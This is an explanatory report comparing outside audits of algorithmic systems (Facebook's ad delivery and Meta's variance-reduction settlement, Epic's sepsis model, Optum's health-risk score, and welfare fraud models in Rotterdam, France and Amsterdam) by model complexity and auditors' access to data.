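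The task force could only recommend a change, but the national transplant network could impose one. In June 2022 the network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates to list patients for a kidney. That December it also required hospitals to look for Black patients already on the list whose waiting time would have started earlier without the multiplier, so that the network could credit them with the lost time.

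## Online advertising from 2013 to 2026

Nobody published the formulas that determine who sees an online ad, and no court forced their disclosure. But anyone with a payment card can buy an ad and get a report on the audience it reached, a kind of test that researchers could not run on COMPAS. Most of what outsiders know about these ad systems comes from people who ran such tests.

An ad reaches people in two steps, targeting and delivery. The advertiser targets the ad by choosing who is eligible to see it, such as all adults in a city. The platform then delivers it by deciding which of those people see it, based largely on its predictions of who will respond. A landlord can target the whole city and still reach mostly white people if the platform predicts that they are more likely to click.

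In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out that the public could check older advertising more easily. Anyone could buy a newspaper and read its job ads, including people the employer had not hoped to reach. On Facebook, a woman who never sees an ad for a lumber job receives no refusal and may not know that the job exists. Online advertising is harder for the public to check because each person sees different ads, and it would be just as hard to check if a points table chose them.

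### How an ad wins

Each time a person opens a page with room for an ad, Facebook holds an auction:

1. It finds the ads whose targeting includes that person.
2. It sets a bid for each ad, usually on the advertiser's behalf and within the advertiser's budget.
3. It predicts how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.
4. It estimates the quality of the ad's images and text.
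5. It combines these numbers into a total value and shows the ad with the highest one.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

Suppose a warehouse and a shoe shop both target Ann and Ben. The figures are invented.

| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Quality | Total value |
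|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job, for Ben | $2 | 2% | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Warehouse job, for Ann | $2 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Shoes, for either of them | $1 | 3% | 0.005 | 0.035 |

Ben sees the job ad and Ann sees the shoe ad, although the warehouse wanted to reach both. If the warehouse had bid $4, its ad would have won Ann's auction too, with a total value of 0.045. The result depends on the warehouse's budget, the shoe shop's bid and the platform's prediction, so an auditor who knows only that fewer women saw the job ad cannot tell which of the three was responsible. Advertisers don't see these values either.

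Predictions of ad clicks once came from regressions. In 2013, Google engineers described a logistic regression that predicted clicks from billions of possible inputs, only a few hundred of which applied to any one case. A year later, Facebook engineers described a regression that took its inputs from boosted trees. In 2019, Facebook published a design for a neural network for the same kind of task, and its engineers later reported training such networks with trillions of weights.

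The companies published these designs but not the trained models. With the weights, a person could have added up the few hundred terms behind one of Google's early predictions, but nobody could have read the whole regression. Since outsiders could not inspect the regressions, they lost no access when the companies switched to neural networks.

### Arrest ads, simulated users and a housing ad

Early audits examined the ads that viewers saw. In 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for more than 2,000 people's names and recorded the ads that appeared. On the Reuters website, which carried ads supplied by Google, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of one background-check company's ads for first names given mostly to Black babies and 48% of its ads for names given mostly to white babies.

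Amit Datta and two colleagues automated this approach in 2015 with a tool called AdFisher. It ran 1,000 simulated users, identified half to Google as men and half as women, and sent them all to the same job sites. It then collected the ads they saw on a news site. Ads for one coaching service promised jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed these ads 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women.

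Both studies could show a difference but not its cause. The background-check company might have chosen different wording for different names, or Google might have learned which wording drew more clicks. Other advertisers might have outbid the coaching service to reach women. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, note that neither study could separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from such influences.

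In 2016, ProPublica investigated Facebook's ad targeting by buying an ad in the housing category and excluding people to whom Facebook had assigned an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes. ProPublica didn't need statistics for this audit, because every advertiser could see the exclusion option on the order form.

Facebook then barred housing advertisers from using some of these attributes. In March 2019 it settled several lawsuits by agreeing to remove targeting by age, gender and ZIP code for housing, job and credit ads. That month the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the federal ban on housing discrimination, charged Facebook with discrimination in both ad targeting and ad delivery. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system discriminated.

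### Different pictures for the same audience

Ali and colleagues published their evidence on ad delivery within days. They had spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads, using only the tools available to any advertiser.

In a test of how budget affects who sees an ad, the same ad ran for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at very low budgets, but less than 45% at high budgets. This fits the theory that advertisers compete harder for women, which makes women more expensive to reach. An employer could therefore reduce the share of women among the people who see its ad just by spending less.

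In the other experiments, the team kept budgets equal and varied the content. One ad was about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, and both targeted adults of any gender. When the ads had only a link and a blank image, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% men and the cosmetics ad's was 40% men. Adding a headline and text changed these shares little. Once the team added pictures, the bodybuilding ad went to more than 75% men and the cosmetics ad to more than 90% women.

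Facebook's software could have been reacting to early clicks or classifying the pictures itself. When the team swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although how often men and women clicked did not change significantly. The team then made pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square but the file still contained the image. Among all US users, men made up about 58% of the audience for ads with invisible pictures of stereotypically male interests, and about 44% for ads with stereotypically female ones. Users could not have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images automatically.

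Race was harder to study because Facebook reported the audience's gender and region but not its race. North Carolina's public voter records include race, so the team uploaded lists of voters arranged by region:

| Region | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Charlotte, Greensboro and two areas around towns named Greenville | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

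If Facebook reported that someone in Charlotte had seen an ad aimed at audience A, that person was probably Black. The team could not classify the views from outside these regions, which made up about 10% of the total.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five pictures. The lumber ads reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. All the ads ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so rival advertisers should have affected them equally, and the difference had to come from how Facebook handled the content.

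The evidence on gender is stronger than the evidence on race. The job ads used a larger version of audience A without the reversed arrangement, so all the white voters lived in one set of regions and all the Black voters in the other. If people around Charlotte were more interested in driving taxis than people around Raleigh, a regional difference would look like a racial one. The housing ads avoided this problem because they ran on both A and B. The people who saw them still ranged from 51% to over 72% Black, depending on the ad.

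These percentages are only for the researchers' own ads. Facebook did not release the racial make-up of the audiences for real employers' and landlords' ads, so nobody outside the company could measure how common such gaps were or calculate an adverse impact ratio for a real employer.

### Pizza drivers and grocery drivers

Facebook could argue that its system showed lumber jobs to people who were qualified for them. US law lets employers advertise on the basis of real qualifications, though it is unclear whether the employment discrimination statute applies to ad platforms at all. Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 study to test this defence. They advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces had different shares of women:

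| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over half of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women fill 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women fill 62% of such jobs at jewellers |

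Somebody who can deliver pizza can generally deliver groceries, so if a platform selected people only by qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same share of women. The workforce figures serve only to predict which ad will reach more men, so it matters little that the Domino's figure comes from a British pay report and the ads ran in North Carolina.

The team ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with different audiences. In all nine Facebook trials, the two ads reached significantly different shares of women, in the direction expected from the workforce figures. On LinkedIn, the difference was not significant in eight of the nine trials and barely significant in the ninth. At the usual 5% level, nine tests of a neutral system would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time.

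The LinkedIn result doesn't prove that LinkedIn delivered the ads neutrally. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from counties, and LinkedIn hid the counties where very few people had seen the ad. In one driver trial, they could classify only 474 of the 806 Domino's views and 426 of the 757 Instacart views. Women accounted for 49% of the classified Domino's views and 54% of the classified Instacart views. With samples of that size, only a gap of more than about 6.5 percentage points would have been statistically significant. Facebook's gaps for the sales jobs were much clearer, with test statistics of 11 or more against a threshold of 1.96.

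Advertisers can ask Facebook to find people likely to apply or to show an ad to as many people as possible. In the first nine trials, the team asked for likely applicants, so Facebook could have said the gaps came from following the advertiser's instructions. When the team instead asked for as many viewers as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine trials.

Pairing the jobs controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad, and a system trained on clicks would learn this. Imana and colleagues argue that the resulting pattern may still be unlawful, because a person's likelihood of clicking is unrelated to her ability to do the job.

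### The settlement with Meta

HUD referred its case to the Justice Department, which sued Facebook's owner, by then called Meta, on 21 June 2022. The department accused Meta of using algorithms that relied partly on protected characteristics to determine who received housing ads, according to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* A court approved a settlement six days later, so no judge decided whether the delivery system had broken the law. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and stopped using a tool that helped housing advertisers find new people similar to those on an existing list.

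Meta also had to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. The eligible share of a group is its share of all the ad views that the targeted users received on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The delivered share is the group's share of views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

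variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but women receive 60% of the views of an apartment ad. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's views from women to men to match the eligible shares.

While an ad runs, the system measures the variance and raises or lowers the ad's bids to reduce it. A machine learning model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid in each auction, so Meta is using one complex model to correct another. The second model doesn't receive the user's race or gender, but it does receive a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance. Users don't report their race, so Meta estimates it from their surname and ZIP code to measure variance by race.

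### Guidehouse recalculates the figures

Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Under the settlement, a certain percentage of housing ads had to stay within each variance limit. The figures below come from two of the reviews and cover ads with at least 300 views:

| Limit on variance | Required share of ads | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
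|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, though it passed one race target by only 1.3 points in the first period. Guidehouse recalculated each figure and matched Meta's results to the first decimal place.

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Guidehouse started from Meta's own totals for each ad. The October edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) explains that records for individual users were not available, so the firm created artificial data to test Meta's procedure. Guidehouse could confirm that Meta had applied the formula correctly to the totals, but it could do little to check whether the totals were right.

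In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in January 2023 that Meta must provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes over access. However, according to Imana and colleagues, the reviewer had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

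The reviews still found some faults. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2024) reports that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as job or credit ads. While following up Guidehouse's work with the artificial data, Meta also found a fault that had made some of its samples of eligible users too small. Guidehouse calculated that neither problem was large enough to make Meta miss a target.

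The settlement's standard was about who saw the ads, so Guidehouse would have learned more from the underlying delivery records than from either model's weights.

### Smaller gaps at a higher price

In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues examined both the settlement's measures and the system itself. They found three weaknesses in the measures.

The settlement's measure of variance is based on views rather than people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by gender.

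The rules also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race in larger ads while leaving the largest 19% of them uncorrected. The researchers had no data on housing ads, so they looked at 32,867 political ads from 2024 and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. This shows what the rules would allow, but it is not evidence that Meta did it.

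Finally, Meta can reduce the variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that was seeing it most, without showing it to anyone new.

The team tested the system by running identical ads in pairs and labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the correction on. An unlabelled housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised other things, including a hair product, golf, university courses and insurance. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure variance by race and half by gender, and spent $20 on each ad.

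Without the correction, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the correction. These percentages are approximate because the team didn't know the eligible shares. It estimated them from the average audience of the corrected ads, which assumes that the correction works. The corrected ads were therefore bound to fall near the estimate on average, though individual ads could still be far from it.

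The findings on cost don't depend on that estimate. Corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more to reach 1,000 people. In four of six tests with the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups compared. Guidehouse could not have noticed the lower reach or higher cost from the data it received.

The two ads in each pair went to different people so that the ads would not compete with each other. Differences in competition from other advertisers could explain some of the gap in a single pair, but are less likely to explain the average gap across 36 pairs.

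Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but without public targets. The hair ad's audience was 43% to 44% Black when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% Black when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. For the uncorrected version, the share was 60% to 65%. This comparison used only one ad with three audiences, but it suggests that the correction was much weaker where no court order required it.

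The higher cost was avoidable, at least in these tests. The researchers split a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate ad for each group. In most comparisons, these ads reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Ordinary advertisers usually don't know the race of their audience, and Meta no longer lets housing advertisers target by protected characteristics, so Meta would have to split the budget for advertisers.

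### Who can still look

The settlement provided for court oversight and regular review through 27 June 2026. Anyone can run the paired test without the court or Guidehouse, as long as the housing label switches the correction on. They can run the same ad with and without the label and check whether the audiences still differ.

Meta also keeps changing the system that auditors have to test. *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October Meta began letting some software partners test a feature for assigning an age range and gender to each version of an ad, while the group of ads stays open to all genders. Meta has not said how its ad delivery system treats these choices. If one version of an ad reaches mostly men, an auditor will need to know whether the advertiser intended that version for men before blaming the platform's predictions.

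Buying ads is the most dependable method because it follows the platforms' rules, but it is expensive. The 2021 study of job ads cost nearly $5,000 and took months to prepare. Imana and colleagues cite a study of political ads that cost up to $13,000. Researchers have to pay again to check whether a gap persists after the platform updates its model.

Simulated users like AdFisher's are cheaper, but most platforms forbid fake accounts. For years, US researchers also feared prosecution, because a federal law against computer hacking could be read to criminalize breaking a website's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics including Alan Mislove, a co-author of the 2019 Facebook study, challenged that law because they wanted to test hiring sites with fictitious job seekers and employers. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not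 a crime under the law. The ruling removed much of the threat of prosecution, but a website can still delete the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

Researchers can also collect data from real users. New York University's Ad Observatory gave volunteers a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing its obligations under a Federal Trade Commission privacy order. A commission official replied that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Three years later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow public posts. CrowdTangle had never shown who received an ad, so its closure affected research on misinformation more than audits of ad delivery.

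The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of ads, with the main targeting criteria and the number of people each ad reached. The archive can show that an employer targeted men, but platforms don't have to report the race or gender of the people who saw an ad aimed at everyone.

The same law also lets approved researchers obtain data that platforms don't publish, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which for Meta is in Ireland, and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, although it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. This could give outsiders the delivery records that Guidehouse lacked. But the research has to concern risks within the European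 Union, so an American tenant who suspects she isn't being shown housing ads cannot use this law to find out.

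## Health and welfare risk models with different degrees of access, 2019 to 2025

A hospital that buys a risk model keeps the scores alongside each patient's race and later health outcomes, the kind of records that auditors of online ads usually lack. Researchers used such records to audit two commercial models that their makers kept secret. Welfare offices have similar records but rarely share them, and journalists who investigated fraud models in Rotterdam, France and Amsterdam got very different amounts of material. All five systems rank people by risk, but they differ in model form and in what outsiders could obtain, which makes it possible to examine complexity and secrecy separately.

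### A secret regression for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of it. The model was a penalized logistic regression, fitted by a method that keeps the weights small, and it scored each patient every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and kept it proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

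Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared Epic's sepsis scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, about the same as COMPAS achieved with defendants.

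With alerts set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. By that standard, a model can score well by detecting that doctors are already treating the patient. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had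 intervened. Epic responded that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. But it would also miss more cases and would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Secrecy made one problem with the model harder for auditors to find. The model used antibiotics as an input, and researchers later named this as a possible reason for its poor performance. A doctor with the list of inputs could have spotted the problem in minutes. Even with that list, someone would have had to compare the model's scores with patients' outcomes to find that it missed two-thirds of cases.

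Other hospitals got different results from the same product. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The weights were fixed, so most of this spread must have come from differences in the hospitals' patients and records and in how each team ran its test.

### Epic switches to boosted trees

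In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses boosted trees and can adjust to each hospital's own past patients. The model became more complex, while its maker, its task and its secrecy stayed the same. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems:

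| | Version 1, regression | Version 2, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7%–14% | 13%–26% |

The researchers again used hospital records, and the switch to trees did not hinder their evaluation. They also checked whether accuracy differed by age, sex, race or ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. This time their results agreed with the maker's figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

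The new version makes one hospital's audit harder to apply to another. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. That excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the improved figures there describe only the other 70%.

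### Costs in place of illness

The other hospital audit concerned a score that helps health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that it applies such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, studied a hospital where patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically and doctors decided whether to enroll those between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

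The hospital's records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They included the insurance claims that fed the algorithm, the resulting scores, patients' self-reported race, and later diagnoses, test results and costs. The researchers also knew that the algorithm's target was each patient's total medical spending. They therefore didn't need the manufacturer's help and had no contact with the company until they had finished. No confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

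The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The model ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients because it predicted spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poverty and mistrust of doctors keep people from getting care. Every weight in the model could have been right for predicting costs, and more accurate predictions would not have fixed the ranking.

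The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same data in the same way, changing only the target:

| Target | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

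The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. It relied on patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve in practice.

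When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, Optum, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new prediction target that combined health with costs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York's regulators called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

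The article does not say what type of model Optum used. A related score that Optum describes in a white paper is the sum of fixed weights for a patient's illnesses and demographic traits, so this model may also have been simple. The researchers did not need to know the model type to find the cause of the gap.

### Rotterdam's 500 trees

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its 30,000 or so welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. On average, it flagged about 1,000 people a year. Some only had to produce documents, but investigators visited the homes of others and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there.

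This is a complex model, with 500 boosted trees of up to nine questions each. Its 315 inputs include age, gender, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries for material on systems like this. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over a trained model. It first sent the code, the list of inputs and its own evaluations, then the model file after a year of negotiations. The city withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead, but the source code of the web page with the charts contained the real records, without names. The city confirmed it had disclosed them by accident.

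To measure the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of these records. They listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, left the other 314 inputs unchanged, and ran both copies through the model. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from gender. They repeated this for the other inputs and counted how many people scored above the cut-off for the riskiest 10%.

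Lighthouse Reports found that scoring people as women rather than men made them 1.25 times as likely to cross the cut-off. Scoring them as having poor rather than good Dutch made them about 2.2 times as likely to cross it. Age had the largest effect and could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with young people scoring highest.

The test also separated the effect of a trait from the effects of other traits that tend to accompany it. In the original records, parents made up almost 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the parents' excess therefore came from other facts about them, such as their relationship history. By contrast, other traits partly offset the effect of gender. Women scored about 0.01 higher than men in the original records, but almost 0.02 higher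 when the journalists changed only gender.

Changing one input at a time can produce implausible profiles, such as someone over 60 with a small child, and the journalists could not try every combination of 315 inputs. They instead built a few typical profiles and found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to cross the cut-off as a single Dutch man. Artificial records that resembled the real ones gave mostly similar results.

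One of the most serious faults was in the training records. The model relied on age more than on any other input, but only 52 people in the records were under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

The city withheld the labels showing who had committed fraud. Without them, the journalists could not calculate error rates for men and women or check whether young people really broke the rules more often. ProPublica could make these kinds of comparisons for COMPAS, even without access to the model. The city's own evaluation found that its model was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's accuracy curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", which is too harsh if the city's figure is right.

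Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, before any journalist could test it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data could bias the results. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had shown bias, which it could not remove despite changing the inputs four times.

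### The French benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored households for the risk of overpayment since 2010. ENAR (2026), a European anti-racism network, says CNAF now produces more than 13 million scores a month. The model is a logistic regression with 33 inputs, so it is much simpler than Rotterdam's.

Anyone at the French welfare agency with the formula could have explained a score by adding up 33 numbers, but outsiders did not have the weights for more than a decade. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained in *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* that no document listed all the inputs and their weights, and that the agency would not explain scores even to people it had investigated because of them. The group's *CAF* quotes a former director who called the algorithm the opposite of discrimination, since "no one can explain why a file is targeted".

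La Quadrature and another group, Changer de Cap, took the matter to France's commission on access to official documents, and in late 2022 they won the right to the code of earlier versions. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*, the newspaper Le Monde asked for the code in June 2023, and CNAF sent complete code for the models it had used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2020. In the current model, CNAF replaced most of the inputs' names with labels such as "variable_1", and even a regression is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what its inputs are.

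The journalists could read the older models directly. A high income lowered the score, while divorce, disability benefits and a low disposable income raised it. They also noticed that emails to the agency affected the score in an odd way. It went down if a person's last email was from the past two months, up if it was three to four months old, and down again at five months.

Most of the people the agency flagged had scores of at least 0.6. A score of 0.52 corresponds to a sum of weights of 0.08, and a score of 0.6 to a sum of 0.41, so adding a third of a point to the sum raises the score from 0.52 to 0.6. The journalists found that the timing of an email could add that much, which could decide whether someone faced an investigation. With Rotterdam's 500-tree model, they would have had to find such a jump by experiment.

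They learned less about how real people fared than in Rotterdam, because they had no records to run through the formula. They reported average scores of 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for a person who works and receives disability benefits. They calculated the lowest and highest possible sum of weights for each profile and averaged the probability curve between them. This method treats every sum in the range as equally common, which is unlikely because people with one financial problem often have others. The averages show which profile the formula tends to score higher, but not the average scores of actual households.

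CNAF did release some totals. Of the households its current model flagged, 35% had to repay money, compared with about 15% in random checks from 2016 and 2017. In 17% of the investigations triggered by the model, the agency owed the household money. CNAF did not release results for individuals, so the journalists could not compare error rates between groups. The agency defended its inputs as statistically sound and free of "discriminatory intent" but supplied no evidence that they were statistically sound. Its director confirmed that it had never audited any of its models for bias.

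In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged CNAF's scoring algorithm in France's highest administrative court, and ten more joined in January 2026. The Syndicat des avocats de France, a member of the coalition, says in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) that the Defender of Rights told the court the algorithm was discriminatory. CNAF published its source code on 15 January 2026 and presented a new model that month as "more transparent".

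### Amsterdam's open pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer review. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like those researchers had used to study COMPAS. It had only 15 inputs, each with its own curve, and they did not explicitly include gender or ethnic background.

When journalists requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately. European privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports received counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight demographic splits, including gender, age and citizenship. These are the figures that Rotterdam and CNAF had withheld. For the first version of the model, the results by nationality were:

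| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage on the measures in the first three lines, and Dutch applicants on the measure in the last. ProPublica and Northpointe had argued over the same conflict, but the city could see it in advance and had to choose which measure to equalise. It chose the one in the second line, so that every group would bear the same share of needless investigations.

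To do this, it retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had needed an investigation and non-Western applicants who had not. Most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared in tests, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

The city then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations than the city's staff had, but it did not find problems at a noticeably higher rate. Amsterdam shelved the project that November.

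The journalists could explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had warranted an investigation, while the city's usual process flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably too low. They could not explain the reversed bias, even though the city had built the model to be easy to interpret. The model's 15 curves show how each fact about an applicant changes the score, but not who will apply in the future or how many of those applicants will have made a mistake.

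This arrangement required some trust, because the city could have returned false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the totals largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, partly because it could no longer recreate the original split between training and test data.

### Form and access compared

The table sorts the five cases by the type of model and by whether outsiders had its code. Even in the cases labeled "open", outsiders did not have full access. Only the Rotterdam journalists came close, and they got the training records by accident. Optum's score is in the complex row because it draws on a large volume of insurance claims, but it may belong in the row above.

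| | Restricted | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | **Epic Sepsis Model, version 1.** Auditors learned how many cases it missed and how often its alerts were wrong, but not how much any input counted. | **French score, versions up to 2020.** Auditors learned what each answer added to the score, but not the error rates for any group. **Amsterdam's Smart Check.** Auditors learned its design and its error rates by group, but not why the bias reversed. |
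| Complex | **Optum's health-risk score.** Auditors learned the size of the racial gap, its cause and a way to reduce it, but not the formula. | **Rotterdam's fraud model.** Auditors learned how single traits changed the scores of real people, but not whether those scores were right. |

The simpler systems, in the top row, did not get the fuller audits, so simplicity was not what made a system open to audit. The most complete diagnosis, with a cause and a tested remedy, was of Optum's score. The auditors never saw its formula, but they had outcomes and race for each patient. The French auditors could read their system's formula line by line but had no records of individual households, so they could not say how often it was wrong about a household.

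Two of the systems changed over time, and comparing each with its earlier self is cleaner than comparing hospitals with welfare offices. The French score remained a regression, but once its older versions became public, outsiders who had been guessing at its inputs could read the weights. Epic kept its model secret while changing it from a regression to boosted trees, and hospital researchers could still run the same tests.

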